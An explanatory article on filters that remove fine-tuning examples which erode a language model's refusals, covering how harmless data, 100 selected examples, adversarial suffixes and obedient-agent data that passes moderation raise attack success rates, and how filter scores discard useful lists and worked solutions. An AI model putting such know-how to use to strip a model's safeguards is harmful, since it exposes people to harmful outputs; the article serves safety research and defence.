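# Task performance lost when safety filters remove useful fine-tuning examples

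## How harmless fine-tuning data weakens safety, and how filters respond

A safety filter scores each example in a fine-tuning dataset by how much it is likely to damage a language model's safety, then removes the highest-scoring examples before training. Researchers began building these filters when they found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Many of the removed examples are useful for training, such as step-by-step solutions and expert answers, so the model may end up worse at the task its developer wanted it to learn. Most of the performance losses that researchers have measured at the usual settings are small, often within the normal variation between training runs. A few are large, and several studies of filters did not measure the loss.

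### Fine-tuning and refusal

Supervised fine-tuning adapts an existing language model to a task with a set of examples, each consisting of a prompt and the response that the developer wants. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make the wanted responses more probable. For prompts xᵢ and responses yᵢ it minimises the sum

−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ).

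This sum has no term for safety, so a model that gives the wanted answer to every prompt in the dataset has a low loss whether or not it would help someone commit fraud.

Companies train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. They train it first on examples of the behaviour they want, including refusals, and then on human judgements of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Researchers call the result an aligned model. Customers then fine-tune it for their own purposes, either on their own machines, as with Meta's open Llama models, or by uploading a dataset to a company such as OpenAI, which does the training.

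Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether a model's refusals survive fine-tuning on harmless data. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used sets of general instructions with answers, then gave each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after training on Dolly. For Llama 2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. In a deliberate attack, training on 100 openly harmful examples raised the share to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama 2. A developer who uses Alpaca or Dolly with no harmful intent will not notice the change if they test only the model's performance on their task.

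Most later papers report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. A lower ASR means a safer model. Papers use different test requests and different judges of what counts as harmful, so comparisons within a paper are much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

Newer models have the same weakness, but to different degrees. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 examples from Dolly and, separately, 10,000 from Alpaca. Before fine-tuning, the models complied with 9.5% to 12.75% of the direct harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 test set. After Dolly, all three complied with about 80%. After Alpaca, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both complied with 61.75%, while Llama 3 8B rose only from 12.75% to 23.75%. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual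 Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found that one pass over harmless data changed compliance with harmful requests by different amounts in different models and languages.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a cause in Llama 3's internal activations. They used one direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and another that separates compliant responses from refusals. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the two kinds of prompt were still clearly separated, but the model had moved considerably further along the compliance direction. This suggests that the model still distinguishes harmful requests but has become more likely to answer requests in general. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the parameters of Qwen3-8B during training on Dolly and found that they drifted steadily in the direction that training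 on harmful answers would move them. Safety fell only moderately while the drift was fastest, and collapsed later. The damage accumulates over many examples, and some contribute much more than others.

### The 100 examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that weaken safety most. They first removed examples with openly harmful keywords from Alpaca and Dolly. From the rest of each dataset, they picked the 100 examples most similar to a small set of harmful answers, using the internals of Llama 2 7B Chat to measure similarity. They fine-tuned the model on only those 100 examples or on 100 random ones, with five runs of each, and tested it with 520 harmful requests.

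The best selection from Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 71.0%, against 13.0% for random examples. On Dolly, the rates were 53.3% and 8.2%. Runs on the selected Dolly examples had a standard deviation of 17.4 points, well below the 45.1-point gap. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, slightly less than the harmless selection from Alpaca.

This suggested that a small part of a dataset causes much of the damage, and that a developer could find and remove that part. Later groups reproduced the pattern on newer models. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a different score and 1,000 examples in each group. The table gives the ASR in percent after fine-tuning on each group alone. He and colleagues used two selection methods, and the table shows results for the one they found more consistent across datasets.

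| Source | Model | Dataset | Highest-scored | Random | Lowest-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 66.5 | 13.0 | 3.8 |
| He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 53.3 | 8.2 | 17.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 52.0 | 25.0 | 0.75 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 79.25 | 55.25 | 7.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 49.5 | 22.5 | 0.25 |
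| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 84.0 | 54.0 | 3.75 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 44.5 | 27.5 | 0.25 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Dolly | 83.75 | 50.5 | 9.5 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues sorted Dolly examples into five groups of 1,000, from the highest risk scores to the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 71.3% for the highest-risk group to 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% for the others. Scores computed on the 8B model also ranked the groups in nearly the right order of ASR for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with one tie at 14B.

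The original scoring method transfers to other models less well than the general pattern does. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked Dolly for Qwen3-8B with He and colleagues' gradient score, the group ranked riskiest gave an ASR of 3.5% and the group ranked safest gave 15.6%. The original examples can also have less effect on other models. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three newer models on He and colleagues' 100 Alpaca examples and graded the replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. On the same kind of requests that He and colleagues had used, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.59, compared with 1.13 after ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after openly harmful data. Qwen3-4B barely changed, averaging 1.04. He and colleagues had chosen the examples using Llama 2, so a developer with a different model probably has to score the data again.

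### The filtering procedure

Safety filters turn the finding around. Instead of training on the riskiest examples to see what happens, the developer trains on everything else:

1. Score every example in the dataset. The risk score is an estimate of the damage that training on the example would do, and most filters compute it by comparing the example with a reference set of harmful answers, refusals or trusted examples.
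2. Rank the examples from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Remove a fixed share from the top. This share is the removal rate, and the examples in it are the flagged examples.
4. Fine-tune the model on the rest.
5. Test the model for safety, with harmful requests, and for task performance: accuracy, or judged answer quality, on the work the developer fine-tuned it to do.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, filtered Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They scored each example against a reference set of 43,469 unsafe answers and removed the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples. Processing the collection for scoring took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then attacked the trained models by appending to each harmful request a string of characters optimised to make the model comply. For Qwen3 1.7B, the attack success rate was 47.7% after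 training on all of Tulu 3 and 37.0% after training on the filtered version. Removing 20% at random did not lower the rate, which was 52.0%.

Researchers usually remove 20% of the examples, mostly because earlier work did. Li and colleagues removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples because SEAL, an earlier filter, had done so, and Zhang and colleagues followed both. "Selecting 80%" of the data, as some papers put it, is the same removal rate.

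Removing risky examples helps less than the 100-example experiment might suggest. That experiment showed that a few examples can do great damage when a model trains only on them, but not that the remaining examples are safe in bulk. When Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of their Dolly sample, the ASR of Llama 3 on DirectHarm4 fell from 79.0% to 60.0%, still far above the 12.75% measured before fine-tuning. Much of the damage evidently came from examples the filter had left in, which is consistent with a slow drift over the whole dataset.

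The interpretation of a filter's results also depends on whether the original dataset was clean or contaminated. A clean dataset has no openly harmful examples, while a contaminated one has a known share of them, usually because researchers mixed them in for the experiment. A filter can lower the ASR by removing material from a contaminated dataset that no developer would want to keep, but everything it removes from a clean dataset is a legitimate answer to a legitimate request.

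A model that refused every request would have a perfect ASR of zero, so careful studies also test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Li and colleagues wrote 110 harmless instructions using dangerous-sounding verbs, as in "kill time", but used them to build their filter, not to test its results. Reddy and colleagues did test for over-refusal, using a benchmark called ORBench. Qwen3 1.7B refused 65.3% of the requests after training on all of Tulu 3 and 65.1% after training on the filtered version, so the lower ASR after filtering did not come from refusing more requests overall.

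### Why toxicity classifiers do not solve the problem

Screening the data with a toxicity classifier, a model that estimates whether a text is harmful, would be simpler but can miss examples that weaken safety. Companies that sell fine-tuning already screen uploads with such classifiers. He and colleagues' 100 flagged Alpaca examples contain nothing harmful, and when Wang, Hu and colleagues ran Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on them, it marked none. Hostile data can also pass. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples without any toxic content that trained a model to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the examples, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on them raised the share of its replies that received the worst grade from 0% to 87.3%.

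A classifier's output can still carry some information about risk. Zhang and colleagues ranked examples by the probability of harm that Llama Guard assigned to them. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on the top 1,000 Alpaca examples led to an attack success rate (ASR) of 43.75% on DirectHarm4, compared with 36.75% for random examples. For Dolly, the top 1,000 led to an ASR of 82.5%, compared with 37.0% for random examples. But the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated least harmful also led to an ASR of 66.75%. A filter keeps the lowest-ranked examples for training, so errors there matter most.

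Reddy and colleagues compared the two approaches when each removed the same amount of data. They had a language model grade every Tulu 3 example for unsafe content and removed the worst 20%. On Qwen3 1.7B, this barely changed the ASR, from 47.7% to 47.3%, while their own filter lowered it to 37.0%. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the content grader lowered the ASR from 11.7% to 8.7%, but removing examples at random also lowered it to 9.7%. Their own filter lowered it to 7.0%.

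Content screening fails here because it examines each text by itself, while the damage comes from how training on the text changes the model. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example showed behaviour that was right in its own setting, but the fine-tuned models also behaved that way in settings where it was wrong. In tests on gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% after it.

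A safety filter judges examples by their effect on the model, so it removes some that a human reviewer would pass. Many of He and colleagues' 100 examples were lists and mathematics questions. Such examples are in the dataset because they teach something, so a filter that removes 20% of the data may also prevent the model from learning some of what the dataset was meant to teach.

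## How a filter scores an example, and why the score ignores usefulness

Most risk scores use reference sets that contain no test questions from the developer's task, and the formulas don't otherwise measure what an example teaches. A very useful example and a useless one can therefore get the same score. The formulas also give reason to expect that good answers will often get high risk scores.

### Gradient similarity

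Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on one example z, a single term of the sum that fine-tuning minimises. The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that gives the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. A training step moves the parameters a short distance against the gradient, with η setting the size of the step:

θ′ = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ).

He and colleagues asked what this step does to a different example z′, which pairs a harmful request with a harmful answer. For a small step, the loss on z′ falls by roughly

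ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. If the dot product is positive, training on z makes the harmful answer more probable, even when z is harmless.

He and colleagues turned this into a risk score in four steps:

1. Collect ten harmful requests about illegal activities, and pair each one with a harmful answer and with a refusal.
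2. Compute the gradient for each pair from the first ten tokens of the response (tokens are words or pieces of words), because the opening usually shows whether the model is refusing. Scale each gradient to length 1, since unscaled gradients favoured short examples.
3. Average the gradients of the harmful answers to get g_harm, and those of the refusals to get g_safe.
4. Compute the scaled gradient g(z) of every training example in the same way, and score it:

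score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩.

The same score can be written as ⟨g(z), g_harm − g_safe⟩, which measures how far the example pushes the model in the direction g_harm − g_safe. Both g_harm and g_safe are averages over the same ten requests, so subtracting them should largely cancel out the subject matter and leave mostly the difference between answering and refusing.

When He and colleagues ranked Dolly by similarity to harmful answers alone, the ranking came out reversed. The 100 highest-scoring examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.9%, and the 100 lowest-scoring gave 47.9%. Including the refusals corrected the order.

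The same kind of calculation can measure usefulness if the reference set is different. He and colleagues adapted theirs from *LESS* (2024), which chooses training data using a reference set of examples from the task the developer cares about. A high score in *LESS* means that training on the example should help with that task. Models trained on the top-scoring 5% of the data beat models trained on a random 5% by 2 to 5 points. He and colleagues replaced the task examples with harmful answers and refusals, so their score doesn't measure whether an example helps with the task.

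Gradients take a lot of computation and storage because each one has as many entries as the model has trainable parameters. Reddy and colleagues developed SimpleLoRIF, a version that needs less of both, to score all of Tulu 3. It uses a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, computes gradients only for the last four transformer blocks (the repeated units of the network), and compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. It scores the whole response instead of the first ten tokens, and compares it only with unsafe answers, not with refusals.

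To choose the number of blocks, Reddy and colleagues tested whether the compressed gradients could predict which mathematics questions a model would newly answer correctly after training. With four blocks, a newly solved question scored higher than another question 68.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gradients therefore carry some information about what examples teach, but SimpleLoRIF does not use that information when filtering because it compares examples only with unsafe answers.

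### Hidden states at one layer

Li and colleagues' filter, LARF, scores training examples without gradients by comparing their hidden states with those of harmful answers and refusals. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of a language model produces for each token. Scoring Alpaca this way for Llama 3.1 8B took half an hour on one GPU, compared with three hours on four GPUs for the gradient method.

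The filter uses a single layer, which Li and colleagues chose by experiment. They scaled the parameters of one layer at a time up and down by 10% or 20%, and counted how many of their 110 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model refused. Refusals changed most when they scaled the 13th layer in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the 18th in Qwen2.5. They also ranked the Alpaca examples separately at each layer from the 11th to the 31st. When they trained Llama 3 on the top 1,000 examples from each ranking, the 13th layer's selection did the most damage to safety.

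The reference set has 100 harmful requests, five from each of 20 categories. Each has a harmful answer, written by a model without safety training, and a refusal. Li and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the final token of the harmful answers to get r_unsafe, and did the same with the refusals to get r_safe. An example with hidden state r then has the score

score = cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe).

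Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The formula has the same structure as the gradient score. The reference set is about harmful requests and the choice of layer depends on refusals, so neither depends on the developer's task, and the calculation doesn't check whether an answer is correct.

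### The compliance shift

Zhang and colleagues built their filter, DataShield, around the direction from refusing to complying. They took 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each response. Subtracting the average for refusals from the average for harmful answers gives the compliance direction v:

v = mean h(harmful answers) − mean h(refusals).

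They chose the layer where the two kinds of response separate most cleanly along v, which was the 14th in the two Llama models and the 19th in Qwen2.5. These layers are within one of those that Li and colleagues had found with a different test.

For each training prompt, let y′ be the answer in the dataset and y the answer that the model would give before fine-tuning. The risk score is the compliance shift,

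shift = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v,

with v scaled to length 1. A high score means that the dataset's answer lies further towards compliance than the model's own. Generating the model's own answer to every prompt would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues replaced h(y) with the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

In a check of this shortcut, the average shift and GPT-4's average judgement of compliance had a correlation above 0.9 across several sets of responses for all three models. The instructions to GPT-4 described a compliant response as one that follows the user's request accurately and fully and completes every sub-task, and a developer would describe a good training example in much the same way.

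However, the correlation shows mainly that the score separates accepting a request from refusing it. It compares averages for whole sets of responses, some of which consisted of refusals. For Alpaca and Dolly, the "compliant" responses were stock openings such as "Sure! Allow me to". The correlation therefore does not show that excellent answers score higher than mediocre ones.

A different filter, also called DataShield, scores examples by the same kind of difference. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured the share of an example's hidden state that lies within a set of directions typical of harmful answers, and subtracted the share that lies within a set typical of refusals. They averaged the result over three models so that the score would work for other models too. Their score has no term for usefulness either.

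### A toy example

Suppose a developer is fine-tuning a model for technical support, and the dataset includes the two examples below. The similarities are invented for illustration.

| Training example | Similarity to harmful answers | Similarity to refusals | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numbered answer that diagnoses why a laptop will not start | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| A one-word label, "hardware", for a customer's message | 0.41 | 0.48 | −0.07 |

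If the filter has to remove one of the two, it removes the diagnostic answer, which is more useful because it teaches the model which faults to check, in what order and why. If an expert corrects a mistake in the diagnosis, the example becomes more valuable to the developer, but its risk score changes only if the new wording alters one of the two similarities.

Real similarities can be much smaller. He and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity to harmful gradients was 0.05 for list examples, 0.01 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and about −0.04 for random examples. These small differences are enough because a filter only needs to rank the examples.

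A high score doesn't indicate quality either. One of the high-risk Dolly examples that Zhang and colleagues printed asks for quick ways to lose money, and its answer opens with an unrelated passage about a government regulation. Removing that example would do the developer little harm.

### Why full answers can score high

If a filter's scores were unrelated to usefulness, it would remove useful and less useful examples at the same rate, and the model would lose about as much task performance as it would from random removal. The loss would be larger only if useful examples had higher risk scores on average. They might if, as Zhang and colleagues argue, harmless fine-tuning weakens safety by making the model more likely to comply with requests of every kind, even though it can still recognise harmful ones.

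The explanation depends on the model representing whether a prompt is harmful separately from whether to comply with it. Zhang and colleagues paired 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts with both compliant responses and refusals, and recorded the hidden states in Llama 3 8B. In the middle layers, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts was almost at right angles to the direction that separates compliance from refusal, so movement along one implies little movement along the other.

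Earlier experiments in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found the same separation by changing the hidden states directly. Shifting them along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while shifting them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of whether the request was harmful.

After harmless fine-tuning, the hidden states for harmful requests moved towards compliance and also slightly in the direction of harmless prompts. The second shift could mean that the model had become worse at recognising harm. Zhang and colleagues offer a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states as evidence that it had not. Harmful and harmless prompts stay clearly separated in the plot.

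Zhang and colleagues compared the original model's probabilities for each token with those of models trained on high-risk examples. On harmful requests, the probabilities differed most in the first few tokens. This fits a conjecture by He and colleagues that list-like examples may shift the opening of a reply from an apology to something like "1. The first step is...". A refusal is much less likely after that opening.

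These experiments measured the movement towards compliance, the change in opening tokens, and the separation between the two directions. The claim that the movement towards compliance causes the loss of safety is an interpretation, because Zhang and colleagues did not report pushing a fine-tuned model back along the compliance direction to see whether its refusals returned. They did show that training on high-scoring examples damages safety more than training on low-scoring ones, but the high-scoring examples also had longer answers, so length or some other feature could account for part of the effect.

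The idea that good answers are risky because they are full and direct is also an interpretation. Li and colleagues similarly proposed that training on long, point-by-point answers may disrupt a model's tendency to refuse, because refusals are usually short. Reddy and colleagues suggested that direct answers reinforce a general pattern of immediate compliance, but described their evidence as only suggestive.

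If these explanations are right, some overlap between risk and usefulness is hard to avoid. Nearly every response in an ordinary instruction dataset complies with a request, and the ones least like a refusal would tend to be those that start the task at once and complete it, which is usually what developers want the model to learn. A filter based on compliance could not separate examples that teach the model to answer legitimate questions well from examples that teach it to answer any question, because both would move the model in the same direction.

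### SEAL and its trusted set

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, used a method that can take some account of usefulness. SEAL learns a weight for every training example, by asking which weights would produce a model that does well on a separate trusted set. For N training examples zᵢ and M trusted examples sⱼ, it solves

minimise over ω: (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(θ*(ω); sⱼ),

where θ*(ω) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ(ω) ℓ(θ; zᵢ).

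The second line is ordinary fine-tuning with each example weighted by σᵢ(ω). The first line adjusts ω, which sets those weights, so that the resulting model has a low loss on the trusted set. SEAL then keeps the examples with the highest weights and removes the rest.

The loss on the developer's data, in the second line, does not stop SEAL from giving useful examples low weights. If an example's weight is close to zero, failing to learn it barely raises that loss. The outer goal is the loss on the trusted set alone, so a useful example keeps a high weight only if learning it lowers the trusted-set loss, or at least does not raise it.

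The full version of SEAL trains two models side by side, one on both the trusted set and the weighted training data, and the other on the weighted training data only. If the first model fits an example worse than the second, the example probably conflicts with the trusted set, so SEAL lowers its weight.

To save computation, Shen and colleagues used a simpler version by default, which drops the second model and lowers an example's weight in proportion to the first model's loss on it. They justified this by assuming that a large enough model could fit every example almost perfectly. But an example can have a high loss because it conflicts with the trusted set or because it contains specialist material that the model has not yet learned. The simpler version could therefore lower the weight of some of the examples the model would learn most from, although Shen and colleagues did not test for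 this.

SEAL's effect on useful examples depends heavily on the choice of trusted set. In the main experiment, Shen and colleagues used training data made up of 90,000 examples from SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset, and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. The trusted set was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca, and the test of task performance also used SlimOrca. A low loss on the trusted set therefore meant that the model had learned the target task well, so the score indirectly reflected usefulness through the choice of trusted data.

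The results are consistent with a small benefit. After SEAL removed 20% of the data, GPT-4 preferred Llama 3 8B's answers on the SlimOrca test to the full-data baseline's 53.9% of the time, compared with 50.8% after random removal. However, the dataset contained unsafe examples, so SEAL could improve both safety and task performance by removing them.

A trusted set of ordinary answers may also make the filter less sensitive to risk. Li and colleagues argued that a set of more than 100,000 such answers inevitably includes some that weaken safety. Their comparison with SEAL cannot show whether this reduces the filter's sensitivity, because they reported identical attack success rates for SEAL's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked examples in all 18 tests, which suggests an error in one of the tables.

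In Shen and colleagues' experiment on clean data, the trusted set was less closely related to the task. The training data came from OpenOrca, the larger collection that SlimOrca was distilled from, but the trusted set came from a cleaned version of Alpaca. SEAL then favoured examples that helped the model with Alpaca's instructions, whether or not they helped with the target task, and the model did very slightly worse on the SlimOrca test than the full-data baseline.

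## Which useful examples get flagged

In Alpaca and Dolly, the examples with the highest risk scores are mostly lists, calculations and long answers to open questions. In Tulu 3, a much larger and more varied collection, Reddy and colleagues found that their filter tended to remove simple, direct examples and keep elaborate ones. The kinds of examples a developer loses therefore depend on both the dataset and the filter.

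### Lists and calculations

He et al. read the Alpaca examples that their two selection methods ranked highest. The top examples from the hidden-state method were all lists or bullet points. Those from the gradient method were more varied. Of its top 100 prompts, 45 asked for a list, and many others asked for a multi-step process or a choice of several items. In Dolly, about half of the top answers began as lists.

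Some of these examples are plainly useful. In one from Dolly, the prompt contains a passage about brewing tea and a request for step-by-step instructions. The answer gives the amounts of tea and water, the temperature and the brewing time in two numbered points. This example teaches a model to pick the practical details out of a text and present them so a reader can act on them.

Other flagged examples are not worth keeping. One from Alpaca asks for the average word length in a sentence about a book by Friedrich Nietzsche. The dataset gives 5.1429, but the sentence has 18 words and 90 letters, so the correct answer is 5.

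He and colleagues then tested whether list and mathematics examples weaken safety even when no filter has picked them. They searched Alpaca for prompts with phrases such as "Give a list of" and "Calculate", and took 100 random examples of each kind. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 39.4% with the list examples and 56.3% with the mathematics examples, compared with 13.0% with 100 random Alpaca examples.

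In a further test, rewriting the answers in random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, raised the attack success rate to 55.5%. Because the requests stayed the same and the answers changed mainly in layout, this is good evidence that the list format itself makes the model less safe. A filter can therefore flag an example for its format even when the developer values its content.

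### Long answers and open questions

Li and colleagues counted lists and measured answer lengths among the 1,000 highest-scoring examples in five datasets: Alpaca, Dolly, Magicoder (programming), PubMedQA (questions about medical research) and MetaMath (mathematics). The ranges in the table cover three scoring models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

| Dataset | Lists per 1,000, highest-scored | Lists per 1,000, average | Answer tokens, highest-scored | Answer tokens, average | Answer tokens, lowest-scored |
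|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 516–872 | 276 | 333–354 | 138 | 26–48 |
| Dolly | 177–222 | 80 | 225–320 | 75 | 14–19 |
| Magicoder | 288–629 | 259 | 452–479 | 361 | 139–231 |
| PubMedQA | 3–4 | 1.5 | 82–93 | 54 | 29–35 |
| MetaMath | 21–28 | 7 | 265–364 | 181 | 60–107 |

The highest-scored answers were longer than average in every dataset and for every model. In MetaMath, they were about 1.5 to 2 times as long as the average answer, but fewer than 3% of them were lists, so the list format can't explain most of the flags there. Longer solutions to math problems usually have more steps, so this filter probably removes many of the worked solutions that a developer would choose to teach a model to reason.

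The scoring model also matters. On Alpaca, Llama 3.1 8B put 872 lists in its top 1,000, while Llama 3 8B put 516 there.

Zhang and colleagues used Dolly's task-type labels to compare the 1,000 examples with the highest risk scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. Brainstorming and open questions were much more common in the high-risk group, while classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage were more common in the low-risk group. This held for all three of their models, and the high-risk answers were again longer.

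Either task type or answer length could explain these results. A classification answer may be a single word, while a brainstorming answer usually lists several ideas, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare short and long answers within one type of task.

Filtering changes the mix of tasks in the fine-tuning data. A developer who wants a model to sort customer messages into categories would lose few relevant examples, while one who wants a general assistant would lose a larger share of the examples that show how to answer open questions.

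A developer wouldn't mind losing some of the flagged examples. One of the high-risk Dolly answers that Zhang and colleagues printed explains how a child can fake a fever to stay home from school.

### Mathematics and code in Tulu 3

Tulu 3 combines many smaller collections. Reddy and colleagues removed 20% of its examples, but the removal rate varied widely between collections. The table compares their gradient filter with the language model that graded every example for unsafe content.

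| Collection | Removed by gradient filter (%) | Removed by content grader (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath (mathematics) | 7.9 | 15.4 |
| PersonaMath (mathematics) | 17.2 | 15.6 |
| OpenMath GSM8K (mathematics) | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| PersonaHub (includes code and mathematics) | 9.2 | 15.5 |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 17.3 | 15.5 |
| No Robots (answers written by people) | 31.9 | 20.2 |

The gradient filter removed less than 20% of each mathematics collection, which is less than random removal would have taken. He and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite. The filter removed almost a third of No Robots and even larger shares of two collections of safety examples, which include refusals.

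Reddy and colleagues found that in mathematics the gradient filter's rates varied while the content grader's were nearly equal, and they conclude that the gradient filter responds to something beyond surface content. But the grader's rates were probably nearly equal simply because of tied scores. The grader gave whole-number scores from 0 to 5, and the researchers chose at random among examples tied at the cutoff. If nearly all the mathematics examples had the same low score, the grader was in effect removing them at random.

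Reddy and colleagues compared the wording of removed and kept examples within each collection, then measured how strongly certain features were associated with removal. They define a feature's relative rate in two ways. One is the removal rate for examples with the feature divided by the collection's overall removal rate. The other is the feature's frequency among removed examples divided by its frequency among kept ones. The last column below shows the removal rates that the two definitions imply.

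| Collection | Feature | Relative rate | Implied removal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | Error message from a failed tool run | 1.71 | 13–14 |
| PersonaHub | Request to write a Python function | 1.74 | 15–16 |
| PersonaHub | Problem using calculus or differential equations | 0.51 | 5 |
| CodeAlpaca | General discussion of software architecture | 1.75 | 27–30 |
| CodeAlpaca | Runnable code in the answer | 0.89 | 15–16 |
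| OpenMath GSM8K | Long repeating decimal | 0.36 | 7–8 |
| PersonaMath | Algebraic manipulation | 0.70 | 12–13 |

Some useful examples look defective, such as the failed tool runs. In NuminaMath, the model writes Python code, reads the output and continues its reasoning. In a typical removed example, the first attempt fails, and the model identifies the error and continues. In one case, the code tries to use a software library that isn't installed. Training on such examples could teach a model to recover from errors, which matters for any model that uses tools.

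The filter still kept most of these examples. It removed failed tool runs more often than other NuminaMath examples, but their implied removal rate was only 13–14%, compared with 20% for Tulu 3 as a whole. Discussion of software architecture was the only feature in the table with an implied rate above 20%.

In PersonaMath, the filter more often removed arithmetic story problems whose solutions track quantities from sentence to sentence, and more often kept solutions that define variables and simplify equations. Based on this pattern and the simple Python tasks, Reddy and colleagues proposed that direct examples weaken safety more than elaborate ones.

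CodeAlpaca does not fit that account. There, the filter tended to remove general advice about architecture, and it removed answers with runnable code slightly less often than other answers. Reddy and colleagues also found no clear pattern in many of the collections, and they did not train models with and without a particular feature to see whether it affected safety, so they call their evidence only suggestive.

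Length does not consistently distinguish removed examples from kept ones. Removed examples were 20% to 40% shorter in six of the 11 largest collections the researchers compared. In four others, the lengths differed by 5% or less, and in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the removed examples were 11% longer.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from the datasets. Most answers in Alpaca and Dolly are short, so a long one stands out. Tulu 3 has many worked solutions, so length may distinguish its examples less. But the dataset is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also found that their filter flagged long answers in MetaMath and Magicoder, which consist largely of worked solutions and code, while the examples Reddy and colleagues removed from PersonaMath were 3% shorter than the rest.

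The studies also covered different parts of the ranking. The top 1,000 examples are only about 2% of Alpaca's 52,000, whereas Reddy and colleagues described the top 20% of Tulu 3. A feature that is strong in the most extreme examples will be weaker in a larger group. This could explain a smaller difference in length, but not why the removed examples were shorter in six collections.

Experiments by He and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the reference set affects which examples get flagged. They used the same gradient method to select examples from the same dataset, Alpaca, with two different sets of ten harmful answers. When the answers came from the category of illegal activities, lists dominated the selection. When the answers contained hate speech, 32 of the top 100 examples were mathematics or unit conversions.

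Reddy and colleagues used a much broader reference set, without refusals. Their filter evidently still found examples in Tulu 3 that damage safety, even though leaving out refusals had reversed He and colleagues' ranking of Dolly. For Qwen3 1.7B, removing the flagged examples lowered the ASR to 37.0%, compared with 46.3% for a version of He and colleagues' score that did use refusals.

How much of an answer a filter reads can also affect what it flags. The gradient score from He and colleagues covers only the first ten tokens, so it responds to how an answer opens and can't measure how long or thorough it is. This may be why both lists and one-number answers appear near the top. The other three filters read the whole answer, so truncation doesn't explain why those from Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues flagged long answers while the one from Reddy and colleagues often flagged short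 ones.

A more likely cause is that two of these filters use hidden states and the third uses gradients. Gradients have a known bias towards short answers, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues traced to the loss. The first token of an answer is hard to predict, as is the end of a very short answer, and short answers have few easier tokens to bring down the average loss. In Dolly, answers of 4 to 9 tokens had losses between 2 and 12, while most answers of 40 tokens or more had losses between 1 and 4. A larger loss tends to produce a larger gradient, and therefore a larger dot product with the reference set.

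Scaling every gradient to the same length helps keep the score from flagging short examples that do little damage. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues left out the scaling, the answers in their highest-ranked group averaged only 12 tokens. Training Qwen3-8B on that group gave an attack success rate of 13.1%, compared with 41.3% for the middle group.

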